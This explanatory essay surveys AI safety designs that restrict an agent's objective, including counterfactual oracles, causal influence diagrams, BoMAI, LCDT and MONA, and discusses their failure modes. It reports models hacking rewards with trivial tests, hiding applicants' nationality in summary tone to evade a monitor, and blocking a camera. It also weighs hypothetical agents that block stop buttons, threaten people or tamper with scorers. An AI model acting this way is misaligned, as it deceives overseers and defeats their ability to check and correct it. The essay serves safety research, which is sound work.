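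Armstrong's reply is reasonable as an answer to the worry about strange inferences, but too weak as an answer to the objection about trades, because the agent in the example does its damage with its first action, before it has seen any evidence about the event. Turning the agent off afterwards wouldn't bring back the 1,000. The reply works better for a system that can only give short answers, since it has few things it could trade away.

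The same difficulty affects Armstrong's example of an AI that is indifferent to whether explosives destroy it. Such an AI plans as if the explosives will fail. One reader pointed out that it would still avoid alarming the person with the detonator, who might have other ways to stop it, such as telephoning the power plant. It would therefore seem fully cooperative until it had enough power to survive anything people could do, and its neglect of the explosives would make little difference to the outcome. Armstrong replied that it might make some difference, because the AI might deal with the other countermeasures first, which would give people time, but he agreed that the example wasn't ideal. The steps the AI takes to prepare for a world in which the explosives fail also affect people in the worlds where the explosives work.

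Armstrong (2015), in *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, also suggests building such schemes around the result of a past process that someone has recorded but not yet revealed. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that the agents would be very sensitive to how people behave in extremely improbable cases. Suppose a button sets off the explosives 99.9999% of the time, and the AI plans for the remaining cases. Christiano thought that if the button failed, the operators would probably panic and turn the machine off anyway. An AI that expects this has a reason to guard against panicking operators, and it must start before anyone presses the button, when it can't yet know whether the button will work.

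Christiano advised planning around reasonably likely events instead of extremely unlikely ones. That would make people's reactions easier to predict, and the designers could test them. It would do less to prevent harm through indifference. If the event in the table had a probability of one half, the agent would still pick b, and the expected loss to people would still be 500.

### Telling the worlds apart first

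The first premise fails if the agent can tell the worlds apart before it acts. A gardening machine that sees the coin land tails can tell that Sam has the plot. If its designers programmed it to do nothing whenever all its options tie, it would leave Sam's worlds unchanged.

However, the machine has to learn the result of the toss before its first consequential action. If it can hire the contractor the evening before the toss, Sam loses his tools even though the machine does nothing the next day. The same is true of any other arrangement that needs no further action from the machine.

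The agent also has to be certain that the event did not happen, since an agent that allows for a faulty sensor will keep working on the small chance that it did. In a discussion of Armstrong's Kennedy example, a commenter argued that the agent might put all its effort into looking for a way to undo the shooting. Once the evidence of the assassination is overwhelming, a conspiracy that faked it and physics that lets someone change the past are both extremely improbable, but the agent gains nothing by planning for anything else.

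Doing nothing must also be harmless, as it is for a machine standing beside an undug plot. If the machine is holding up a wall when it learns the result, the designers would need to specify a safe way to stop and decide whom it should be safe for.

An agent that could always recognise excluded worlds and stay idle in them would almost certainly do nothing for its designers, because their own world is very unlikely to be an included one. False thermodynamic miracles avoid this problem by making an included world look exactly like a normal one, so the agent carries on working. The agent is useful only if it can't tell the worlds apart, but in that case its policy can also harm its designers.

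### No path from the agent to people

The other way to rule out effects is to leave no causal path from the agent's actions to anything people value, which is a stronger requirement than indifference. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) uses diagrams in which arrows show what influences what. If no path of arrows runs from any of the agent's decisions through a given thing to the agent's utility, the agent is guaranteed to be indifferent to that thing and has no incentive to control it.

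In a diagram of the tails worlds, an arrow runs from the machine's decision to Sam's lawn, because digging ruins lawns. A normal utility function adds a second arrow, from the lawn to the machine's utility. Restriction deletes the second arrow, which is enough to make the machine indifferent to the lawn. But the machine can still ruin the lawn by digging unless the first arrow is removed too.

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, describes a world without the first arrow in *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes*. Imagine a universe in two halves, with people in the left half and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the right. The people choose the AGI's utility function at the start. After that, neither half can affect the other, and no message can pass between them. Each side has a utility function over the whole history of the universe, which adds a part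 for the left half to a part for the right half. The AGI's expected utility for an action a is then

EU(a) = E[u(left)] + E[u(right) | a],

where E stands for an average weighted by probability. The first term doesn't depend on a, so the AGI can ignore it, much as a restricted agent can ignore the constant for its excluded worlds.

The two constants have different origins. In Turner's universe, the term is constant because nothing the AGI does can alter the left half, and the people there are safe even if the AGI would dearly like to harm them. A restricted agent's term is constant because its designers wrote the same number for every excluded world. The agent still lives in whichever world turns out to be actual, alongside the people, and its actions still change what happens to them. If H measures how well things go for people, then around a restricted agent

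E[H | a] = P(¬X) · E[H | a, ¬X] + P(X) · E[H | a, X],

and the action appears in both terms.

Many researchers accept instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, such as gathering resources. Turner thinks people sometimes jump from this thesis, and the existence of a smart AI and humans, to the conclusion that the AI will find a way to hurt the humans. He considers the conclusion usually true, but the universe he describes is a counterexample, so the danger depends partly on the structure of the environment. He assumes that the AGI uses something like causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it would cause. He notes that an AGI using a different decision theory might commit itself to threats against people it can't physically reach, which would bring in acausal trade.

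One commenter objected that the thesis still holds in the divided universe, because an AGI alone in its half may still want to preserve itself, improve its thinking and technology, and acquire resources. Turner accepted this and edited the post to clarify that he was criticising only the inference from the thesis to harm. His clarification also applies to restricted agents. Such an agent is an ordinary maximiser in the included worlds and may have the usual reasons to seek power there. With no barrier between it and people, it will seek power in the excluded worlds too.

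Another commenter doubted that the stakes were lower. People can care about places they will never see, and for those who do, an AGI that ruins the right half is as bad as one that ruins an equally valued part of their own half. The commenter argued that the stakes depend on what people value, and that anyone can lower them by ceasing to care. Turner replied that an AGI that can't kill you and your civilisation is clearly less dangerous than one that can. He added that most mistakes in its utility function would leave the right half merely worthless, since designers would have to be quite good at alignment before an AGI would create humans there and harm them. Both have a point, but only Turner's matters for restricted agents, where the worry is about people who already exist.

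Another objection was that the barrier rules out many promising alignment methods. People would have to put their values into code, send it across once and hope it worked perfectly. They couldn't correct the AGI after watching how it behaved, because letting information back would let the AGI affect them. Turner said he wasn't recommending his universe as a setting for thinking about alignment. A real barrier like this would also make the AGI useless to the people on the other side, because it couldn't send them answers or cures.

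One participant suggested that if the AGI did well, people could release the same design in their own half. That would give an AGI that wanted to be released a reason to behave well until then. Another participant asked why good behaviour in an empty, unobserved region should be evidence of good behaviour on Earth, where almost everything people value is. A milder version of this question applies to a restricted agent, because designers may know how it would act in a world where the event happens but not what the same actions would do in a world where it doesn't.

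### Routes into the excluded worlds

Without a barrier, or a reliable way to tell the worlds apart and stop, effects can reach the excluded worlds by several routes:

- **Shared policy.** The agent does what works best in the included worlds, and the same actions have consequences everywhere else.
- **Sacrifice.** The agent gives up something in the excluded worlds, often something that belongs to other people, in exchange for a gain in the included ones.
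- **Subagents.** The agent builds or starts another agent, which goes on acting in the excluded worlds and may have goals of its own there.
- **Other agents.** Someone who does care about the excluded worlds changes what the agent does in them, by making it an offer or a threat, or through acausal trade.

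## When can it be proved that the agent has no reason to influence the excluded worlds?

A restricted agent provably has no reason to influence an excluded world if nothing it can change there affects its utility. Researchers check this condition with causal influence diagrams, and they have designed other agents to satisfy a similar condition for part of the actual world. The proofs show that an agent gains nothing from such influence, but they don't rule out that it will have effects there anyway.

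A causal influence diagram is a graph with three kinds of node. A decision node stands for a choice the agent makes, a utility node for something it tries to maximise, and a chance node for anything else that can vary. An arrow into a decision node marks something the agent observes before it chooses. Any other arrow means that the node it starts from directly affects the node it points to. The arrows never form a loop.

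### The restricted machine as a diagram

The diagram for the gardening machine that must act before the coin toss has a decision node for planting or leaving the ground bare, and a chance node for the coin. Two more chance nodes represent the plot. "Ruth's plot" can be planted, bare or not hers, and "Sam's plot" can be planted, bare or not his. Arrows run from the decision and the coin to both of these nodes. No arrow leaves "Sam's plot", but one runs from "Ruth's plot" to the machine's utility, which is 10 if the plot is hers and planted, 4 if it is hers and bare, and 3 if it isn't hers.

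If the diagram had used a single node for the ground, that node would have needed an arrow to the machine's utility, because the utility depends on the ground in the heads worlds. The diagram would not have shown that this dependence disappears on tails.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, defines two incentives that such a diagram can help to rule out. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable W if influencing W is part of how it gets its utility. To test for this, let the agent follow its best policy, but reset W alone to the value it would have had under some other decision d. Write W(d) for that value. The agent has the incentive if, for every optimal policy and given what the agent has observed,

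E[U with W reset to W(d)] ≠ E[U].

The table shows this test applied to both versions of the machine. Each reset sets one person's plot to the state it would have had if the machine had done the opposite.

| Machine | Best action | Expected utility | Ruth's plot reset | Sam's plot reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Leave bare | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Restricted | Plant | 6.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

The original machine has a control incentive over both plots. The restricted machine has one only over Ruth's.

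Carey also proves that a diagram without numbers allows a control incentive over W exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through W to a utility node. If there is such a path, some choice of numbers would create the incentive, but the diagram doesn't show whether the actual numbers do, or how strong the incentive would be. If the machine can load the coin, for example, the diagram needs an arrow from the decision to the coin, which creates a path through the coin and Ruth's plot to the utility. The machine may then have a reason to tamper with the coin, but it still has no reason to care about Sam's plot.

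The other incentive covers side effects. An agent has an impact incentive on W if every optimal policy makes W differ, on average, from its value under a baseline policy by more than a chosen threshold. Suppose the baseline is to leave the ground bare, and the difference is 1 whenever Sam gets a planted plot. The restricted machine's only optimal policy is to plant, and Sam gets the plot half the time, so the average difference is 0.5. The machine therefore has an impact incentive on Sam's plot for any threshold below 0.5, though it has no control incentive over it.

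A diagram allows an impact incentive whenever W and a utility node both lie downstream of the decision, even on separate branches. Restricting the objective therefore removes the control incentive over Sam's plot but leaves the impact incentive. The printed definition of an impact incentive excludes variables downstream of the decision, but this must be a mistake, because the theorem applies only to those variables.

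### Holding one path at a default

Sometimes the thing an agent should leave alone does affect its utility. For example, a system that recommends articles may be rewarded for clicks, which depend on what readers believe, so it may gain by making their beliefs more predictable. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call such a variable "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. They let the utility depend on the delicate variable, but calculate that utility as if the agent's choice had no effect on the variable.

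To do this, the designers pick a default action ā and work out the value that the delicate variable Z would take under it. Call that value Z(ā). They then score each real option a by its ordinary consequences, with Z held at the default:

score(a) = E[U(a, Z(ā))].

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so and takes the short path. The agent with the path-specific objective calculates its score as if the person stayed on the path whatever it did. The short path then earns nothing even if the agent pushes the person, so the agent takes the long path.

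If the person falls in for some other reason, or because the agent pushes them by accident, the agent observes this, updates the held position and takes the short path. When Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person in by mistake and then took the short path. Its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43, although it never pushed anyone in order to get past.

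Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent which is optimal for this objective has no control incentive over the delicate variable, Z. In the objective's diagram, no arrow reaches Z from the decision or from anything the decision changes. Those influences still exist in the real world, so the proof doesn't rule out side effects. They therefore add a condition called stability. A variable is stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Sam's lawn isn't stable, because ordinary digging for Ruth's potatoes is enough to ruin it.

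The same problem appeared when Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in a simulation of article recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The users became more interested in whatever they were shown. Over 100 runs, three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it. They caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, and an accurate recommender changed them faster because it kept showing users the same topics.

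Carey points out that penalising changes in a variable gives the agent a control incentive over it, because the agent then gains by keeping the variable near its baseline. If political content creators were drawing users towards extremism, a recommender with an impact penalty on changes in users' preferences would have a reason to suppress the creators' material, whereas one with a path-specific objective would have no reason to cause the drift or to stop it. Which is better depends on whether the designers know what they want people's preferences to be, and they chose the path-specific objective because they did not know this.

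Nobody can observe the clicks that would have followed if the agent had acted one way and its users' beliefs had developed as though it had acted another. Beyond a single time step, experiments can't measure these clicks without further assumptions, so the designers need a simulator or an approximation.

### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed using a physical barrier to cut the path. Their agent, BoMAI ("Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence"), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise only the reward from the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the remaining steps earn no reward.

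By the time the agent's actions can affect the outside world, it has already received all the reward it was trying to maximise, so power over that world would come too late to be useful. This argument doesn't depend on the agent not knowing that the outside world exists. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same agent, points out that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer this without ever observing that world.

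However, the agent has to learn how its world works, and it might learn the wrong diagram. Cohen and colleagues imagine an agent that thinks its reward is the number stored in the computer, when its reward is really what the operator gives. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories fit all the evidence. An agent that believes the first might have a reason to influence the outside world, because it could expect more reward from tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that changes the stored number.

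To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues adjust the weights the agent gives to models of the world before it has any evidence. A model that uses ℓ cells of memory to predict what happens during an episode gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, ten extra cells reduce a model's starting weight by a factor of about a thousand. A model that tracks the outside world during an episode should need more cells than one that treats it as frozen until the door opens.

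They call a model "benign" if the rewards in an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode have caused. Their theorem states that the probability of the agent eventually using only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. It depends on three assumptions:

- The true environment is among the models the agent considers.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true one.
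- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The first assumption makes the agent impractical, since it has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. The second is plausible but unproven. Cohen and colleagues looked at programs that scored above the median on OpenAI Gym, a public leaderboard for learning agents, and found that memory use rose with the size of the environment. This is only indirect support, because the theorem requires comparing two models of the same room. The theorem also gives no limit on how long the agent may take to settle on benign models. Lowering β makes success more probable, but it also puts the true model at a disadvantage to any false model that needs less memory, so the agent would presumably need more evidence to learn the truth.

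An unambitious agent can still affect the outside world through the operator, who leaves the room with its answers. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent has an incentive to give answers that are convincing but may not be correct. They don't consider this dangerous, because people could find the faults, question the agent again and improve the procedure. That seems right for a flawed mathematical proof, but people might discover a fault in a medical treatment only after patients had taken it.

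### Planning in a different world

Designers who can't seal off the agent can change the world in which it plans. In Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, the agent learns about the real world as accurately as it can, then builds a deliberately different planning world. It finds the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real one. One version of the agent acts indefinitely but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. Another has a stop button that works in the real world but does nothing in the planning world, so the agent sees no direct benefit in protecting itself from the button.

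A restricted agent that can't influence the event behaves like a planner of this kind. Holtman's method also covers events that the agent can influence, because an agent that plans as if the coin always lands heads has nothing to gain by biasing the real coin.

Holtman distinguishes two agents. Only the agent in the planning world has the original reward function, and the real agent just carries out the choices that agent makes. Holtman argues that someone who expects an intelligent enough agent to notice that the real button reduces its reward, and to remove the button, is confusing the two. Anyone who insists on describing the real agent as a reward maximiser can always invent a reward function that rewards it for doing exactly what it does.

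The reply deals with the direct incentive, but Holtman describes an indirect one that remains. Suppose the agent wants paperclips and considers threatening to kill people unless they help make paperclips. The people in its planning world react as real people would, and they are more likely to give in if they can't reach the stop button. The agent therefore has a reason to block the button first, even though the button wouldn't stop it in the planning world. In the diagram, designers have cut the path from the button to the agent's own operation, but a path still runs from the button through people's behaviour to the paperclips.

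### Believing that one influences nobody

LCDT, a variant of causal decision theory, goes further and cuts every causal path that runs through other agents. When an LCDT agent compares its options, it assumes that none of them will change what any other agent decides, including its own future self. It expects others to act on what they already thought it would do, whichever option it chooses. Deception works by changing someone's behaviour, so an LCDT agent should see no advantage in it.

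A critic argued that the rule, applied consistently, implies that the agent influences nothing. Suppose someone is flying a kite that the agent can burn. Before deciding, the agent gives itself a 10% chance of burning the kite, and therefore a 90% chance that the person will be able to steer it left or right. Under LCDT, that 90% can't change when the agent decides to burn the kite. The agent must believe either that burning the kite does nothing, or that the kite is almost certainly gone while its owner is probably still flying it. The same applies to almost any action, because anything with consequences changes what someone else can do later.

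One of the rule's proposers argued that the agent's model isn't contradictory, because the agent cuts the link to the other person and adjusts its expectations to match. He said the agent could still be useful for work that doesn't require influencing anyone, such as imitating how a person would answer a question. Another proposer accepted that the model is incoherent, but argued that the incoherence arises only when the agent makes a decision and doesn't interfere with what the agent learns about the world.

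The critic then raised the problem of side effects. An LCDT agent would accept any amount of harm to other agents for a tiny gain elsewhere, and might delete itself to free up disk space because it expects its future self to carry on as before. The second proposer was content with this because, in his view, LCDT is meant to produce an agent that never deceives, so the agent would make such mistakes openly during training, where developers could correct them. That is a reasonable defence of LCDT as a way to expose bad behaviour, but in making it he concedes that the rule does not prevent harm. He also came to see a problem with using the agent as an imitator. An accurate simulation of a person may contain something that counts as an agent, and LCDT would then stop the agent from reasoning properly about its own simulation.

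### Tests on trained models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested an objective with a similar cut on language models and in a small simulated world. They were working on reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers don't want. Some hacks take several steps, because an early action makes a later one easier to reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this by scoring each action on its own reward plus all the rewards expected to follow. MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", scores an action only on

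immediate reward + approval.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its results. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has none beyond the current step.

In the first test of MONA, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. It earned a reward for valid and correct tests, but not for covering the problem well. Over ten training runs with each method, ordinary training produced models that wrote correct but trivial tests and then passed them. These models earned more measured reward than the MONA models but did worse on a separate set of good tests. Models trained with either method came across the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.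 The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which may have affected how it learned.

In the second test, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In five runs with each method, both kinds of model almost entirely avoided the penalty. But the ordinary models scored higher than was possible without using nationality, and their performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application. They had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. In one example, the model described the same finances more doubtfully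 for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA models scored about as well as they could without nationality, and changing it did not affect their performance.

In the third test, a simple agent on a grid was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and collected a reward for each of the two boxes. The MONA agent pushed in only one box. When the researchers added noise to its approval signal, it did the intended task less consistently. A somewhat longer planning horizon could then work better without leading the agent to block the camera.

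These results depended on where the approval came from. Another version of the loan test kept the single-step objective but based approval on how well a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision. The model being trained soon learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries. Although its objective formally contained no future rewards, the approval already included their effects.

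Carey's thesis gives a simpler example of the same problem. A Q-learner estimates the total reward each action will lead to and picks the action with the highest estimate. It can have a control incentive over the next state of the world if the diagram shows it maximising reward, but it has none if the diagram shows it maximising the estimate, because the path from its action to the estimate doesn't pass through the next state. The system behaves identically in both cases. A missing path in the diagram is therefore weak evidence of safety if someone has fitted the agent's objective to what happens along that path.

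Even with independent approval, MONA removes only the incentive that training creates. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model might pursue a multi-step hack for reasons it acquired elsewhere. It can also hack its reward in one step, for example by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. It also still has a control incentive over the approval itself, so it may gain by persuading a human overseer that a bad action will turn out well. They advise making each step no larger than people can evaluate accurately.

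## Can a system rewarded only when its answer goes unread be trusted when it is read?

Such a system gains nothing by manipulating the people who read its answers if it optimises only its reward for the current question and can't tamper with its scoring. Its answers may still mislead readers, because each one is a forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it.

The system is a kind of oracle, an AI whose only action is to answer questions. Even if an oracle is otherwise contained, it can affect the world through its answers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes an oracle that is rewarded for accuracy and predicts that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. If enough people trust this self-fulfilling forecast, the company goes bankrupt and the oracle receives its full reward. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*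 (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a worse case, in which at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. The paper's main remedy, the counterfactual oracle, is the most fully developed use of a restricted objective.

### One question, two branches

An episode begins when someone asks about a quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter. The oracle commits to an answer, o. A random device then determines whether an erasure event, E, happens.

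- If E doesn't happen, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
- If E happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

Let R be the score for accuracy, and let I_E be 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. The oracle's reward is

R′ = I_E · R.

The included worlds are those in which E happens. Every world in which people read the answer is excluded and has a utility of 0.

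The score has to make honesty the best policy. A proper scoring rule does this, because its expected value is highest when the answer equals the average value of the quantity. One such rule is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign. Write μ for the average value of F when nobody reads the answer, and V for the variance of F in those worlds, which measures how unpredictable it is. Then

expected reward = P(E) · [−V − (μ − o)²].

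An unread answer can't change μ or V, so the best answer is μ, no matter how rare erasures are. An answer designed to persuade people to open the box would earn 0 if they read it and probably a poor score if they didn't.

The oracle must be unable to influence the random device, just as the gardening machine must be unable to influence its coin. This score penalises the oracle for every erasure, so the oracle would prevent erasures if it could.

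*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the two branches as separate causal diagrams. When people read the answer, it affects the world, but nothing affects the reward. When they don't, the world affects the reward, but the answer doesn't affect the world. Neither diagram has a path from the answer through the world to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to steer events.

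Readers still learn something, because the oracle has to answer before it knows whether E will happen. They see the forecast it prepared for the automatic scorer, much as the concert robot's unchecked customers got the treatment it had planned for checked ones. The method works best when the answer is a number, since only one number is optimal. If the oracle is allowed to write a paragraph, many wordings might score equally well, and its reward gives it no reason to avoid one that happens to do harm.

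### A hundred scored answers out of ten thousand

Suppose the device erases 1% of answers and the operators ask 10,000 questions. They can read about 9,900 answers, and the oracle is trained only on the 100 or so that were erased. If they raise the erasure rate to 10%, the oracle gets about 1,000 training examples, but the operators lose about 1,000 answers.

A hundred lessons may be too few if the questions vary widely. If 50 of the 10,000 questions concern shipping insurance, there is a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, chance that the device erases none of the answers to them, and the oracle would then get no feedback on the subject. If a question takes three years to resolve, the oracle must wait three years for that feedback. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, count the expense and delay among the method's drawbacks.

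The 100 scored questions are at least a fair sample. Wei Dai (2019) explains in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that, in machine-learning terms, an erasure means the device has picked that question for training. The device picks after the oracle has answered, and the oracle can't predict the choice. The average error on the 100 questions therefore estimates how accurate all 10,000 answers would have been if nobody had read them. Training never stops, so the oracle can adjust when the questions change, though Dai warns that it might perform very badly in the meantime.

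Operators can spoil the sample of unread answers if they lose the first oracle's answer and ask a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle expects this, it will forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. For this reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking again. Rubi and Johannes think operators would probably do it anyway, perhaps after rewording the question.

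Someone also has to find the true answer to the question during an erasure. For example, asking "Will this medical treatment work?" is useful only if doctors test the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden.

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman has the erasures happen only in the oracle's planning world, so people can read every real answer. But the oracle has to use its own model to calculate what would have happened without its answer, and there are no real erasures to check that calculation against.

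### Right about a world that never heard the forecast

Armstrong and O'Rorke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecasts were hidden, profits ranged from 0 to 25. When investors and customers heard the forecast for a company, its profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones.

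Suppose a company would make 6 if nobody heard the forecast, and 70% of that plus 60% of the forecast if people did hear it. The trained counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, and once people hear this the company makes 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come exactly true, so an oracle scored on its public forecasts would be rewarded for giving it. More training wouldn't bring the counterfactual oracle's forecast any closer to 7.8, because it already forecasts perfectly in the cases that count towards its reward.

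How much this matters depends on why people asked. If the oracle forecasts that a dam will fail this winter, engineers can use the forecast to prevent the failure, even though strengthening the dam makes the forecast wrong. An investor who needs to know a company's profit after the forecast is published gets the wrong number if publication changes that profit. The design is least useful for questions such as whether there will be a run on a bank, because the outcome may depend mostly on what people hear.

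Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to the counterfactual question itself. Someone who has asked a question and read the answer can't be in a world where nobody reads it, so if beliefs affect the outcome, the answer "describes the wrong world". He prefers a forecast that stays true after it is published, but more than one forecast may do so. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will also read the answer. Announcing a probability of 0.1 would make that the true probability, and the same holds for 0.9 and, more precariously, for 0.8. An oracle that picked one of these would be making a decision about her future.

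Heitzig removes the choice by having the oracle report a set of values under a rule fixed in advance. In simple cases the set is a range. One end is the value that would occur if the oracle declined to answer, and the other is the self-fulfilling value that people would reach by starting there and repeatedly updating the forecast. For the company above, the range would be 6 to 10.5, which would be more useful to the investor than 6 alone. To calculate the range, however, the oracle must know how people would react to reports that nobody will publish, and Heitzig leaves open how it could learn this. The counterfactual oracle avoids the problem because it never has to predict its own influence.

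### A predictor with no reward

Christiano asked whether the design needed a utility function at all, and Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, concluded that it didn't. A sequence predictor takes a series of past observations and predicts the next one. Let h be the history so far, x the next observation and p the prediction. Whenever the operators erase a prediction, they add a special message, e, to the history. They then have the system make its best prediction of x given h and e, even on occasions when they are going to read the result. If no information leaks out during an erasure, then

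P(x | h, e, p) = P(x | h, e, p′)

for any two predictions p and p′, so the choice of prediction can't affect what it is about. Here the designers restrict the system to the erasure worlds by conditioning its prediction on them, which replaces the constant utility elsewhere.

The operators can also run the predictor without assuming an erasure and compare the results. For the company above, it would predict 6 with the erasure message and, if it found the self-fulfilling value, 10.5 without it. Armstrong suggests using this difference to estimate how manipulative a prediction could be. The operators could also use it to decide which questions to avoid, since a large difference means that the unread forecast is a poor guide to what will happen if people read it.

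### Choosing from a short list

The second design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, the low-bandwidth oracle, is rewarded even when people read its answer. It can choose only from a short list of answers that the designers have judged safe, such as "yes" and "no". For a more expressive oracle, they could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Nobody has to hide any answers, so an oracle that is asked 10,000 questions can learn from all of them.

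Suppose the list L contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the oracle must name the one whose shares will do best this week. Its reward could be

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r is the final rank of the one it named. It earns 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst.

This oracle still has an incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer when the oracle gives none is still the best when it gives one. Suppose that, without an answer from the oracle, company A would come first and company B third. If being named lifts a company one place, B can reach only second, so A remains the best answer. If it lifts a company two places, the oracle does as well by naming B as by naming A, and its choice partly decides which company comes first.

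On the other hand, people can use their own judgement to reward this oracle. If they want to know which research project is most promising, they can fund the project it names and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The counterfactual oracle, by contrast, needs a question precise enough for an automatic system to score the answer.

The short list is a problem when a question has many possible answers. Five binary digits allow only 32 messages, so designers might check that each is safe. To choose among 1,024 answers, they could ask one oracle for the first five digits and another for the last five, but they would have checked only the halves. If they can't score the first oracle until the second has answered, each can supply half of a message that gets them released. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise breaking a question into parts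 only if people can check and reward each part before asking for the next. A single oracle that cared about its total reward over several questions could assemble a dangerous message in the same way.

### Caring about later questions

The counterfactual oracle is also supposed to maximise only its score in the present episode. If it maximises its total score over all 10,000 questions, it can gain by influencing its readers, because they decide what to ask next. Suppose a distorted answer would lose the oracle 1 point if scored but, if read, would add 0.001 points to its score on each of the remaining 9,999 questions that is scored. At an erasure rate of 1%, the distortion loses 0.01 points on average and gains about 0.1, so the oracle distorts its answer. Rubi and Johannes point out that the direction of this influence depends on the exact objective. An oracle that maximises total accuracy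 would steer its readers towards asking a rapid stream of easy questions, whereas one that minimises total error would steer them towards asking none.

In the discussion under Wei Dai's post, the main reply was that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for giving up accuracy now to gain an advantage later. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a model to reduce its error on the current episode, so it should push the model away from such sacrifices. Christiano said that most algorithms in use are known to optimise reward within each episode, at least roughly.

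Some training methods would encourage a model to take a longer view. One commenter imagined a procedure that scrambles the model's settings after every failure but not after a success. A model that lasts long under this procedure will tend to be one whose behaviour brings about its own later successes. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, thought that even gradient descent might produce a model with long-term goals, because such models could be simpler or easier to find. Dai expected training to keep shortening the model's time horizon, but he also thought training could go wrong in too many ways to address one by one.

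The reply is convincing about the training signal, but it doesn't cover a model that has long-term goals and answers accurately whenever it sees no worthwhile chance to influence later questions. Such a model would make no errors for training to correct.

### Tampering with the score

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scorer. Turner thought this was a large assumption, because the scorer is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle. He argued that designers who make the scorer very hard to hack are still running a system that looks for ways to hurt them, as they would be if they relied on a box. No person looks at the answer when there is an erasure, so people also might not notice an attack on the scorer.

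Dai replied that the operators could store the answer in protected memory, obtain the true value independently and have a very simple program measure the distance between the two. He thought this would be much less risky than letting people see the answer first. Christiano added that gradient descent wouldn't select for hacking the scorer, so the issue was what goal the trained model would end up with.

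This led Dai to see a difficulty he had missed. An oracle might aim for a low recorded error, and would then hack the scorer if it could. It might instead aim for a small real distance between its answer and the true value, but then it could break out of its box and change the true value. The designers need a third kind, which reduces the distance while treating the true value as something it can't influence, even if it can. All three kinds behave identically in training unless one finds a way to interfere. Dai called the third "a rather unnatural kind of agent", wondered whether training could feasibly produce it, and added a note to his post saying he had changed his mind.

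### Oracles that learn from one another

Self-fulfilling forecasts can return even if every oracle works as intended. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. When one firm's device erases an answer, the other firm's forecast is usually still public, so each oracle learns from outcomes that the other has influenced.

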